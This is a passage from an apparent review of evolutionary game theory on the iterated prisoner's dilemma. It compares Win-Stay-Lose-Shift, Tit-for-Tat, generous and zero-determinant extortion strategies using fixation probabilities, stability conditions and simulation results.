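If mutations are small, x rises towards the limit at which defectors earn as much as the residents. Larger mutations can take the population past this limit. For example, with b = 1.5 and c = 1, WSLS mutants can invade residents with x = 0.4. In a large population with rare errors, WSLS grows to one third of the population and stops there, because the residents do better if it is more common than that. Against this mix, a defector earns 0.54 per round, more than the 0.5 from mutual cooperation, so ALLD can spread.

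These stricter variants therefore did little to extend the range of costs over which cooperation evolved in the models of Baek and colleagues. Under weak selection, when players could cooperate with any probability, a variant of WSLS was the most favoured strategy up to a cost of about 0.45 times the benefit. When players could use only the 16 deterministic strategies, WSLS itself was the most common up to about 0.46. At low costs and stronger selection, populations cooperated more when limited to the deterministic strategies, partly because approximate versions of WSLS recovered more slowly from mistakes.

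In Nowak's simulations of large populations with frequent mutation, strategies with intermediate probabilities helped cooperation. When mutants could use only the 16 near-deterministic strategies, these populations no longer reached the maximum payoff in any prisoner's dilemma. Whether intermediate strategies help or harm cooperation evidently depends on how many different strategies are present at once.

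### Why WSLS players cannot start cooperation

In a population of defectors, a TFT player loses almost nothing, but a WSLS player loses c every other round. In a long donation game without errors, WSLS players earn more than defectors only when their share of a large population exceeds

$$x^*=\frac{c}{b-c}$$

In the running example, this threshold is one half, while for TFT it approaches zero as games get longer. WSLS also benefits less than TFT from meeting its own kind more often than by chance. A small cluster of WSLS players must play more than a fifth of their games with each other to do better than the surrounding defectors.

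WSLS is unlikely to overcome its disadvantage against defectors by chance. In the running example, with an infinite game, a 1 per cent error rate and β = 1, a single WSLS mutant takes over a population of 100 defectors with a probability of about one in 20 million, compared with about one in 15 for TFT.

WSLS can invade ALLD if c is small enough relative to b. By the one-third rule, under weak selection a WSLS mutant in a large population does better than a neutral one when x* is below one third, or b > 4c. Baek and colleagues found that WSLS could invade ALLD in a population of 100 when c was small. The condition for WSLS to prevail over ALLD in the long run is different, and under weak selection it is b > 3c.

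Learning may offer another way out of defection. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) modelled players who can't see each other's strategies, so they infer them from a limited number of moves and choose their own accordingly. When everyone defects, players learn little about how the others would respond to cooperation. Kim and colleagues argue that players can then move from full defection to WSLS, provided that cooperation costs little and their observations leave enough uncertainty.

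Without such help, WSLS players depend on another strategy to remove the defectors first. TFT can do this, and WSLS can then replace TFT. Each step has a probability of about 0.07 per mutant in the population of 100, so this route is far more likely than a direct invasion by WSLS.

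## Which strategy wins when all compete in a finite population

A WSLS population can keep defectors out, but it usually arises only after TFT has removed them. How common WSLS becomes therefore depends on which other strategies can appear and how easily each replaces the others. If mutations are rare, we can calculate how common it becomes from contests between pairs of strategies alone.

### From takeovers to shares of time

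The table shows the probability that a single mutant takes over in the running example, with an infinite game, a 1 per cent error rate, 100 players and β = 1. A zero means a probability of less than one in a billion.

| Residents | ALLD mutant | TFT mutant | ALLC mutant | WSLS mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | – | 0.067 | 0 | 1 in 22 million |
| TFT | 0 | – | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| ALLC | 0.64 | 0 | – | 0.40 |
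| WSLS | 1 in 460,000 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only ALLD, TFT and ALLC are available, the population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. On average, it takes 15 TFT mutants before one replaces ALLD, 1.6 ALLC mutants before one replaces TFT, and 1.6 ALLD mutants before one replaces ALLC. If all mutants are equally likely, the time the population spends at each strategy is proportional to the average number of mutants needed to replace it, so the population spends 82 per cent of its time at ALLD.

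Usually there are several routes into and out of each strategy. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the share of time the population spends at strategy i, and ρ<sub>ij</sub> the probability that a mutant using j takes over from residents using i. In the long run the population must arrive at each strategy as often as it leaves, so

$$x_i\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\,\rho_{ji}$$

These equations determine all the shares, since the shares must also add up to 1. The mutation rate does not appear in them, because rarer mutations slow every move equally.

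If only ALLD and WSLS are available, each resists invasion by the other. But an ALLD mutant is about 48 times as likely to replace WSLS as a WSLS mutant is to replace ALLD, so the population spends 98 per cent of its time at ALLD. Adding ALLC makes no noticeable difference, because ALLC mutants can replace neither strategy.

Adding TFT as well raises WSLS's share from 2 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. The contest between WSLS and ALLD is unchanged, but it now takes only about 15 TFT mutants before one takes over an ALLD population, compared with 22 million WSLS mutants when TFT was absent. WSLS can then replace TFT directly or replace the ALLC players who displace TFT.

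### Two thresholds for WSLS

In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in large populations generally. They used the Moran process for an infinite game with rare errors, let the mutation rate go to zero and then let the population size go to infinity. They call a strategy selected if its share of time approaches 100 per cent. In the donation game, their results are:

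| Available strategies | Selected strategy |
|---|---|
| ALLD, TFT | TFT |
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC | ALLD |
| ALLD, WSLS, with or without ALLC | WSLS if b > 3c and selection is weak enough; ALLD if b < 3c |
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC, WSLS | WSLS if b > 2c; ALLD if b < 2c |

The population spends nearly all its time at one strategy because small fitness advantages multiply. With two strategies, the ratio of their shares of time equals the product of their fitness ratios over every possible mixture of the two. If b = 3, c = 1 and the background fitness is 10, WSLS players are on average about 0.15 per cent less fit than ALLD players, even ignoring errors. A population of 10,000 has 9,999 possible mixtures, and the product over all of them favours ALLD by a factor of about two million.

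The threshold of 3 comes from risk dominance. Under weak selection, each fitness ratio depends almost linearly on the difference in payoffs, and that difference rises steadily with the share of WSLS players. Its average over all mixtures is therefore its value when each strategy has half the population. WSLS players earn b − c from each other and −c/2 from defectors, while defectors earn b/2 from WSLS players and nothing from each other. WSLS comes out ahead if

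$$(b-c)-\frac c2>\frac b2$$

which means b > 3c. The running example lies exactly on this boundary. In the population of 100, ALLD has the edge there partly because errors cost WSLS players more. The other reason is that nobody plays against themselves, so a WSLS player has one fewer WSLS partner than a defector does.

Stronger selection raises the threshold to as much as 3.6, because a given difference in payoff changes the fitness ratio more when both players' fitness is low. WSLS players fall behind when most of the population defects and everyone earns little, so their losses count for more than their later gains.

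With TFT available, WSLS only has to resist ALLD once established, not invade it. Resisting ALLD requires b > 2c, regardless of the intensity of selection, which affects how quickly a rare defector disappears among WSLS players but not whether the defector earns less than they do.

TFT faces a small barrier to invading ALLD, although this argument treats the invasion as easy. When players make errors, a lone TFT player among defectors earns *cε* less than they do. In the running example, TFT players overtake defectors once they make up about 1 per cent of the population. With 10,000 players and a background fitness of 10, a TFT mutant is still about 19 times as likely as a neutral one to take over. Even this low barrier becomes hard to cross as the population grows without limit, but if errors are rare, the barrier that keeps ALLD from replacing WSLS is far higher.

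The same obstacle explains why ALLD wins when WSLS is absent. ALLC replaces TFT, and ALLD replaces ALLC, with probabilities that stay well above zero in populations of any size. The probability that TFT replaces ALLD shrinks towards zero as the population grows, so a very large population spends almost all its time at ALLD.

For general payoffs, Imhof and colleagues need two conditions to guarantee that WSLS wins when all four strategies are available. One is 2R > T + P, which lets WSLS resist defectors. The other is

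$$\frac{R+S+T+P}{4}>P$$

which means that two TFT players who make errors still earn more than two defectors. It always holds in the donation game. With T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 3.5 and S = 0, however, WSLS resists ALLD but TFT players earn only 3.25 from each other. TFT then can't displace defectors, and WSLS has to win the harder contest without its help.

### Adding generous players

GTFT is missing from these proofs because including it made the mathematics too difficult. Imhof and colleagues instead calculated numerically the share of time spent at each strategy, for 10,000 players with c = 1 and a background fitness of 10. The table shows the percentages for the three main strategies. TFT and ALLC together always account for less than 2 per cent of the time.

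| b | Strategy | Without GTFT | GTFT with q = 1/10 | GTFT with q = 1/3 | GTFT with q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ALLD | 97.4 | 35.9 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| | WSLS | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | GTFT | – | 63.3 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | ALLD | 92.0 | 30.3 | 45.7 | 89.1 |
| | WSLS | 6.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| | GTFT | – | 67.4 | 48.8 | 6.1 |
| 2.5 | ALLD | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| | WSLS | 96.5 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 95.7 |
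| | GTFT | – | 2.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

At b = 3, the population spends practically all its time playing WSLS in every version. Without TFT, the same payoffs would favour ALLD by more than a million to one.

The results for b = 1.5 and b = 2 follow the limit on safe forgiveness, q < 1 − c/b, which is one third at b = 1.5 and one half at b = 2. GTFT does badly when q is at or above the limit, and it holds about half the time or more when q is below it. The rule that defectors win whenever b < 2c therefore depends on leaving out sufficiently strict versions of GTFT.

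At b = 2.5, all three versions of GTFT are safe from ALLD, yet WSLS beats them easily. This is probably because ALLC can still displace GTFT but not WSLS.

### When mutants can use any reactive strategy

Choosing one value of q by hand is somewhat arbitrary. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, Imhof and Nowak (2010) instead let mutants use any reactive strategy. A computer draws a mutant strategy at random, calculates its fixation probability among the residents, and replaces the residents with it with that probability. Repeating this with many new mutants shows how much time the population spends in each part of the square of possible p and q.

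Adaptive dynamics allows only tiny changes, so a population near ALLD stays there. In the finite population considered here, a mutant can be very different from the residents, and chance can help it spread. The population can therefore leave defection and later return to it. LaPorte and Nowak report that the population spends most of its time close to ALLD or GTFT.

Imhof and Nowak also ran "knock-out experiments," removing particular strategies to see what difference each made. TFT only weakly promoted cooperation, while ALLC strongly promoted defection.

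In the four-strategy model, WSLS depended on TFT because no other strategy could readily invade ALLD. Removing TFT probably matters less among all reactive strategies because many of them are close to TFT and can invade ALLD in much the same way. ALLC's strong effect fits the way GTFT populations usually break down, becoming too forgiving before defectors invade.

LaPorte and Nowak simplified this process enough to solve it exactly, by assuming that payoffs alone determine nearly every takeover. If the residents' p − q exceeds c/b, any mutant strategy whose users would cooperate with each other more than the residents do can invade. If p − q is below c/b, any mutant strategy whose users would cooperate less can invade.

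This rule makes it possible to measure how much the choice of strategies matters. Suppose that mutants must be more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so p > q. The residents favour more cooperative mutants in a fraction (1 − c/b)² of this half of the square. Cooperation is more common than defection if that fraction exceeds one half, which means

$$\frac bc>2+\sqrt2\approx3.4$$

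If mutants can also have p < q, and one in 10,000 mutants replaces the residents regardless of payoffs, cooperation needs b to be about 4.4 times c. These extra strategies reward defection more than cooperation, and including them raises the benefit that cooperation needs by almost a third. Rare mutation also matters, since Tkadlec and colleagues found that more frequent mutation helps reactive strategies to cooperate.

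### Own moves and intermediate probabilities

WSLS is not a reactive strategy, so GTFT's success among reactive strategies can't show how the two compare. Baek and colleagues studied four sets of strategies in populations of 100 with a 1 per cent error rate. They separately varied whether players could consider their own last move and whether players could cooperate with intermediate probabilities.

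Under weak selection, all n strategies in a finite set have shares close to 1/n. The deviation for strategy i is proportional to

$$L_i=\frac1n\sum_j\left(\pi_{ii}+\pi_{ij}-\pi_{ji}-\pi_{jj}\right)$$

where π<sub>ij</sub> is what a player of i earns against a player of j. Each term compares i with one rival in the same way as risk dominance does. A strategy can therefore have the highest L without beating every rival, if it beats some of them by a wide enough margin. For infinitely many strategies, an integral replaces the sum. The strategies with the highest L are:

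| Available strategies | Low cost | Intermediate cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four deterministic reactive | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD |
| All reactive | GTFT-like, for c/b below about 0.25 | Defect after C, rarely cooperate after D | ALLD, for c/b above about 0.4 |
| 16 deterministic memory-one | WSLS, for c/b below about 0.46 | ALLD | ALLD |
| All memory-one | WSLS-like, for c/b below about 0.45 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | ALLD |

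Letting players remember their own last move nearly doubles the highest cost of cooperation at which a cooperative strategy comes first. Allowing intermediate probabilities of cooperating matters a great deal for reactive players because it makes GTFT possible, but it adds little for memory-one players, who already have WSLS.

The most common strategy can still account for a minority of the population's time. With selection strength w = 0.1 and a low cost of cooperation, WSLS led the 16 deterministic strategies, but the population spent only 26 per cent of its time at WSLS, compared with 11 per cent at ALLD. At a higher cost, ALLD led with 27 per cent and WSLS had 8 per cent. Under much stronger selection (w = 10), WSLS reached close to 100 per cent when the cost was low.

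The strategy (0, 1, 0, 0) is an odd winner. Its players cooperate only after the other player has exploited them. Two of them usually defect, but if one cooperates by mistake, that player keeps cooperating until another error occurs. On average they earn (b − c)/4 each. A defector among them would earn more, b/3, so ALLD could invade easily.

A random memory-one mutant, however, almost never has exactly ALLD's probabilities. It normally has some chance of cooperating after every outcome, even after exploiting the other player. Once the mutant cooperates, the (0, 1, 0, 0) player goes back to defecting. Exploitation is therefore brief, and in the limit of rare errors the mutant earns exactly what it would earn among defectors.

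Baek and colleagues conclude that judging how well a strategy resists invasion requires knowing which mutants are likely to arise. A better strategy makes little difference if mutation practically never produces it.

The distribution of mutants also affects WSLS. In most of the simulations, mutants were equally likely to have any cooperation probability between 0 and 1. When values near 0 and 1 were made much more common, cooperation increased only slightly with a 1 per cent error rate, but much more with a 0.01 per cent error rate, especially at intermediate costs.

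In these populations, successful players often used strict variants of WSLS, cooperating only occasionally after mutual defection. They were slow to resume cooperation after a mistake, but this lowered their payoffs only slightly because mistakes were so rare. More forgiving mutants therefore had only a small advantage and might take a long time to invade.

### How much depends on the list of strategies

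The traditional trio of ALLD, TFT and ALLC favours cooperation because two of the three strategies are cooperative. Under weak selection all three have similar shares, so cooperative strategies are more common almost by default. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* tested this in a population of 20 with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Including every strategy that responds to the other player's last move reduced cooperation modestly but noticeably. Players who cooperated once and then always defected could be about as common as ALLD.

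The formula for L shows how much a single addition can change the ranking. In an infinite donation game with rare errors, L for ALLD among the traditional three is

$$\frac{5c-b}{6}$$

so ALLD is the least favoured of them if b > 5c. Adding Anti-Tit-for-Tat, which does the opposite of the other player's last move, changes L for ALLD to c. ALLD is then the most favoured strategy whatever the benefit, because defectors can exploit the newcomers in every round. The payoffs of the game are the same in both cases.

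WSLS's position is less sensitive, as long as some other strategy can break up defection. Applying the same formula to different sets gives the benefit at which WSLS overtakes ALLD under weak selection:

| Available strategies | WSLS overtakes ALLD when |
|---|---|
| ALLD, ALLC, WSLS | b > 3c |
| ALLD, ALLC, WSLS, TFT | b > 2.2c |
| All 16 deterministic memory-one strategies | b > 2.2c |

Adding TFT lowers the threshold for WSLS considerably, but adding the other 12 deterministic strategies barely changes it. The threshold stays near 2, the value Imhof and colleagues found for large populations. This limit comes mainly from the payoffs, because defectors can invade WSLS below it.

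GTFT ranks high among reactive strategies largely because that set excludes WSLS. In the calculations for 10,000 players, WSLS leads by a wide margin when both strategies are available and b is at least 2.5c. When b is below 2c, the payoffs rule out WSLS, but a strict enough version of GTFT can still resist defectors. Whether such a version appears in the results depends on which values of q the modeller includes, or on how often mutation produces them.

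## Invaders from larger strategy sets

The comparisons so far involve short lists of strategies, or players who remember only one round. A strategy that resists every rival in one of these sets may still be vulnerable to one the modeller left out. If nobody makes mistakes, every deterministic strategy is vulnerable to some other strategy.

### Stability with and without errors

TFT, WSLS and ALLD are pure strategies, meaning that they never choose a move at random. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable. Two players with the same pure strategy play the same sequence of moves every time they meet, so they never use the responses their strategy specifies for other sequences. A mutant that differs only in those responses earns exactly what the residents earn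 until a third strategy appears whose moves trigger them. The mutant can then earn more than the residents.

Suppose that the residents play TFT and the mutant plays Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Each earns 2 per round against the other. A few players then appear who use Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects in the first round and copies the other player afterwards. A TFT player and a suspicious player take turns defecting, and in the running example with δ = 0.9 the TFT player earns 0.89 per round. A Tit-for-Two-Tats player overlooks the suspicious player's first defection, after which both cooperate, and earns 1.70 per round.

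The same method works against any pure strategy if the game is long enough. The third player leads the game to a point where the resident and the mutant would respond differently, then cooperates forever with the mutant and defects forever against the resident.

Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that errors can restore stability. If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every sequence of moves occurs sooner or later, so every response affects payoffs. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence. ALLD meets this condition, and so does a modified version of TFT.

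This is a slightly stricter version of subgame perfection, so ordinary TFT fails, while WSLS passes in the running example if δ exceeds one half. GTFT can never pass, because forgiving at random is a best response only when forgiving and retaliating give the same payoff, and then a mutant that always forgives or always retaliates does equally well.

Errors stabilise both WSLS and ALLD, so Boyd's result doesn't favour cooperation over defection. This protection against invaders can also be too weak to matter in a population of 100, as TFT's success among defectors shows.

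### Invasion in steps

Without errors, a resident strategy can be replaced in two steps. A neutral mutant spreads by drift, and then a different mutant, which could not have invaded the residents on their own, invades the mixture. The standard example is the decline from TFT through ALLC to ALLD. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this two-step process an indirect invasion and describe a similar route out of defection.

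That route starts with suspicious players, who always defect against ALLD and so spread among defectors by drift. The next mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs used above and δ = 0.75, this mutant loses 0.44 per round against ALLD but earns 1.25 against a suspicious player, who cooperates in return. The mutant does better than the residents once suspicious players make up about 26 per cent of the population.

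García and van Veelen tested how often such steps occur by simulating players with no fixed limit on memory. Each strategy was a finite automaton, which is a list of states. A state specifies a move and which state comes next, depending on whether the other player chose C or D. TFT needs two states and ALLD needs one. Mutations could add or delete a state, change a move or redirect a transition, so any automaton could eventually arise. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, each 1 higher than in the running example.

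The populations started with ALLD and then moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. In large populations the common strategies were almost always Nash equilibria, yet none of them lasted. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in a population of 1,000.

García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies would not end the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutants arise than on intelligence. Their conclusion is convincing for games without errors, which they simulated. Errors give most otherwise neutral mutants a small advantage or disadvantage. Cycles can still occur, as they do among ALLD, TFT and ALLC, but the theorem no longer guarantees them.

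### Forcing a relation between the two payoffs

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a class of memory-one strategies that seemed to threaten cooperative players more directly. A player using one of these zero-determinant (ZD) strategies can force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. The name comes from a matrix in the original proof whose determinant is zero.

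Hilbe and colleagues give a simpler derivation. In a long game, a player must switch from C to D as often as from D to C, give or take one switch. With the outcome frequencies written as before, the player's own move first, this means that

$$(1-p_1)v_{CC}+(1-p_2)v_{CD}=p_3v_{DC}+p_4v_{DD}$$

Now let the player pick three constants α, η and κ and set

$$\begin{aligned}p_1&=1+\alpha R+\eta R+\kappa\\ p_2&=1+\alpha S+\eta T+\kappa\\ p_3&=\alpha T+\eta S+\kappa\\ p_4&=\alpha P+\eta P+\kappa\end{aligned}$$

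Substituting these into the identity and collecting terms gives

$$\alpha\,\pi_{\text{own}}+\eta\,\pi_{\text{other}}+\kappa=0$$

The other player's strategy does not appear in this equation. That strategy affects how much the two players earn, but their payoffs always fall on the line the ZD player has chosen. The only restriction is that all four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a ZD player in the running example wants to earn exactly twice as much as the other player. This requires κ = 0 and α = −η/2. Choosing η = −0.2 gives α = 0.1 and the strategy (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0). Against someone who always cooperates, the ZD player cooperates in five rounds out of seven. The cooperator then averages 3 × 5/7 − 1 = 1.14, and the ZD player averages 3 − 5/7 = 2.29, which is more than the 2 each would get from mutual cooperation.

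Such a player is an extortioner. Any change that raises the victim's payoff raises the extortioner's by twice as much, and the victim does best by cooperating in every round. The table shows what this extortioner and various opponents earn in a long game without errors:

| Opponent | Opponent earns | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.14 | 2.29 | 2 |
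| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 0.73 | 1.45 | 2 |
| WSLS | 0.42 | 0.84 | 2 |
| TFT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same extortioner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TFT is a ZD strategy that forces equal payoffs. Against an extortioner who enforces a two-to-one ratio, payoffs can be equal only if both are zero, so TFT players are immune to extortion but gain nothing. GTFT and WSLS players do gain something, but only half as much as the extortioner.

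The last column shows why extortion fails in a population. Extortioners earn nothing from each other. Against TFT, GTFT or WSLS players, they earn less than the 2 per round that players of the same rule earn with each other, so a rare extortioner in a population of any of these rules earns less than the other players. Rare GTFT or WSLS players among extortioners immediately earn more than the extortioners, and TFT players do so once there are two of them.

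*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) shows that WSLS players always earn more than extortioners in a population of more than 1 + χ players, where χ is the ratio the extortioner enforces. When χ is 2, four players are enough. Only unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can't drive extortioners out. In the paper's example, the two coexist, with one extortioner for every four cooperators.

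Extortioners can help cooperation by removing defectors, as TFT does in the four-strategy model. An extortioner among defectors earns the same as they do, so a single extortion mutant takes over a population of 100 defectors by drift with probability 0.01. With β = 1, a single WSLS mutant then replaces the extortioners with probability 0.35. Hilbe and colleagues therefore call extortioners catalysts. In their simulations, extortion was never the most common strategy.

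Extortion can succeed when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and their symbionts, because extortioners then never meet each other. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulation, hosts that evolved more slowly than their symbionts came to extort them and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. The symbionts adapted to each host by cooperating, while the hosts evolved too slowly to start defecting against these cooperative partners.

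### From extortion to generosity

ZD players can also use their control to guarantee the other player the better deal. A generous ZD player enforces

$$R-\pi_{\text{other}}=g\,(R-\pi_{\text{own}}),\qquad 0<g<1$$

so that whenever cooperation breaks down, the generous player falls further short of R than the other player does. GTFT is one of these strategies. In the donation game, its ratio is

$$g=\frac{b(1-q)-c}{b-c(1-q)}$$

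With q = 1/10 in the running example, g is 0.81. A defector earns 0.3, which is 1.7 less than the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the GTFT player earns −0.1, which is 2.1 less. TFT is the limiting case g = 1. The other limit, g = 0, is GTFT at its maximum safe forgiveness, q = 2/3, where the other player gets R whatever they do.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which ZD strategies are robust, meaning that under weak selection no mutant takes over with a probability above 1/N. They proved that in the donation game a cooperative ZD strategy with g below 1 is robust exactly when

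$$g\ge\frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

This is 0.51 for a population of 100 and approaches one half as the population grows. For GTFT in a large population, the condition is q ≤ (b − c)/(2b + c), or two sevenths in the running example. That is much stricter than the limit of two thirds that keeps out ALLD, because the proof covers every possible mutant.

The dangerous mutants are those that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. For instance, a player could defect in the first round, cooperate from then on if the other also opened with a defection, and otherwise defect forever. The opening works as a secret handshake. In a large population without errors, these mutants overtake the residents at the following shares:

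| Residents | g | Share at which the mutants earn more |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 50% |
| GTFT, q = 1/10 | 0.81 | 45% |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 0.43 | 30% |
| WSLS | −0.33 | 17% |

By the one-third rule, weak selection favours a mutant that starts to outperform the resident strategy before it makes up a third of the population. GTFT with q = 1/3 narrowly fails to resist this mutant, and WSLS clearly fails. TFT resists it, but Stewart and Plotkin don't count TFT as robust.

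WSLS is not a ZD strategy, but Stewart and Plotkin extend their scale to other cooperative memory-one strategies, and WSLS has g = −c/b on this scale. The negative value means WSLS is not generous, which is consistent with its players exploiting unconditional cooperators after a mistake.

Selection among ZD strategies leads from extortion to generosity. In any population of more than two players, some robust generous strategy can replace any ZD strategy whose users don't fully cooperate with each other. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, with b = 3 and c = 1. All began with extortion and, on average, moved to generous strategies.

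They then let mutants use any memory-one strategy. Except when very small, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous ZD strategies as they would have if payoffs had no effect. These strategies fill only a tiny part of the available space, so populations could still have been near them only rarely. Selection also strongly favoured strategies close to WSLS.

When generous ZD strategies competed directly with WSLS, the winner depended on population size, the mutation rate and the other strategies present. Generous strategies did particularly well when mutations were frequent. These results show that WSLS doesn't always win among memory-one strategies, but they don't show that generous strategies are better in general.

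### Partners and rivals

ZD strategies are a small part of the memory-one strategies and do not include WSLS. But the mathematics behind ZD strategies also yields a broader classification that covers all three rules. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes most well-known strategies as either partners or rivals.

Two players who use the same partner strategy earn R each. If one of them deviates, that player can never earn more than R, and can earn exactly R only if the other player does too. The second condition makes the definition slightly stricter than that of a Nash equilibrium. In a long donation game, GTFT with q = 1 − c/b is a Nash equilibrium but not a partner strategy, because a defector can earn R while the GTFT player earns less.

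For games with continuation probability δ, Hilbe and colleagues give conditions on all memory-one strategies. A partner must cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and must satisfy

$$(T-R)(1-\delta+\delta p_4)<\delta(R-P)(1-p_2)$$

$$(T-R)(1-\delta+\delta p_3)<\delta(R-S)(1-p_2)$$

The inequality with p₄ ensures that ALLD earns less than R. The inequality with p₃ ensures the same for a player who defects after every round of mutual cooperation and then cooperates until the partner cooperates again. Together, the two inequalities are enough to keep out every other deviator, however long its memory.

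In the running example with δ = 0.9, the two sides of each inequality are as follows:

| Strategy | Against constant defection | Against repeated single defections | Partner if |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0.1 < 1.8 | 1.0 < 2.7 | δ > 1/3 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 0.4 < 1.2 | 1.0 < 1.8 | δ > 1/2 |
| WSLS | 1.0 < 1.8 | 0.1 < 2.7 | δ > 1/2 |
| Grim Trigger | 0.1 < 1.8 | 0.1 < 2.7 | δ > 1/3 |
| ALLC | fails (1.0 > 0) | fails (1.0 > 0) | never |

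All three rules are partners here, though TFT remains one in shorter games. Grim Trigger meets the definition most easily, even though one mistake destroys cooperation between its users. The definition covers only error-free play, so it doesn't show whether a strategy can recover from mistakes.

Rivals make sure that they never earn less than the other player. A memory-one player is a rival if they defect in the first round and after mutual defection, and if

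$$\delta(p_2+p_3)\le1$$

ALLD is always a rival strategy, and so is the extortion strategy above, for which p₂ + p₃ is 0.8. Rivals are never the first to cooperate, so two of them defect forever. Partners are never the first to defect, so no strategy can be both a partner and a rival in a game of finite expected length. TFT is both only in an infinite game, where the first round doesn't matter. ALLC and Tit-for-Two-Tats are neither, because opponents can exploit them.

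Few strategies are partners or rivals, but populations in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations were close to one of these classes much more often than chance would predict. Partners did well when cooperation was valuable, the population was large, the game was long and errors were rare. Rivals did well in very small populations and short games.

According to Hilbe and colleagues, Stewart and Plotkin later showed that all partner strategies are robust in large populations. WSLS is a partner, so this seems to contradict their 2013 result. The strength of selection probably explains the difference. The handshake mutants above start at a disadvantage against WSLS, which hardly matters when selection is weak. But in a population of 100 with β = 1, a single mutant takes over with a probability of only about 0.001, well below the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant.

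### What longer memory adds

A player who remembers more rounds can adjust retaliation and forgiveness more finely. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues extended WSLS to longer memories in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (2017). Their players cooperate only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last n rounds, and WSLS is the case n = 1.

After a defection, two such players defect together for n rounds and then both return to cooperation. A defector gets to exploit them only once every n + 1 rounds, so they resist ALLD in a long game if

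$$(n+1)R>T+nP$$

which is b/c > (n + 1)/n in the donation game. The running example gives these values, with the cooperation rate for a 1 per cent error rate:

| Rounds remembered | Resists ALLD if | Defector earns | Stable if δ exceeds | Defections per mistake | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (WSLS) | b > 2c | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 97.1% |
| 2 | b > 1.5c | 1.00 | 0.37 | 5 | 95.2% |
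| 3 | b > 1.33c | 0.75 | 0.34 | 7 | 93.3% |

Longer memory thus removes much of WSLS's weakness against defectors while only modestly slowing its recovery from mistakes. The stricter memory-one variants of WSLS recover more slowly for the same protection. Players who cooperate with probability one half after mutual defection resist defectors as well as those with n = 2, but a mistake leads to four rounds of mutual defection on average instead of two.

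Memory also lets generous players distinguish a single lapse from persistent defection. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues worked out in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) which strategies of this kind are partners. Suppose that a player in a long donation game looks only at the other's last two moves. Someone who alternates between C and D pays c every other round, and someone who always defects pays nothing. Neither can gain as long as the player cooperates

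- always after two cooperations,
- with an average probability below 1 − c/(2b) after one cooperation and one defection, taking both orders together,
- with a probability below 1 − c/b after two defections.

In the running example, the limits are five sixths and two thirds. A player who counts defections over the last n rounds can cooperate with any probability below 1 − (k/n)(c/b) after seeing k of them. With ten rounds of memory, the limit after one defection is 97 per cent. GTFT players must cooperate with probability below two thirds after every defection, because they can't tell whether it was the first or the tenth. Tit-for-Two-Tats fails the test because its users always forgive a single defection, so a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 2.5 per round against them.

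Other work confirms that more elaborate strategies compete strongly with the familiar rules. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) calculated fixation probabilities for every pair among 164 strategies. Players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player contests. The researchers also used artificial evolution to train strategies, some of which developed handshakes, sequences of moves that let them recognise their own kind, without anyone designing them. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, while the best invaders were those trained to maximise their total payoff.

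In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments of different types and found none that did well in all of them.

### How to choose the competitors

If adding an omitted strategy can overturn a result, modellers need a principle for choosing which strategies to include. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recommends unbiased sets, so that evolution determines which strategies matter. Even strategies that stay rare belong in these sets, because they can enable a population to move into or out of defection, as suspicious players do.

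The choice of strategy set can affect cooperation much more than in the 2025 paper's results for strategies that respond to the other player's last move, where cooperation dropped modestly. A striking example is a public goods game in which people can contribute to a common pool, pay to punish others or stay out altogether. Cooperation thrives with four hand-picked strategies, in which only contributors punish and only non-contributors are punished. It collapses with the 24 strategies that arise when anyone can punish anyone, but recovers with a set of nine that excludes punishment by or of those who stay out.

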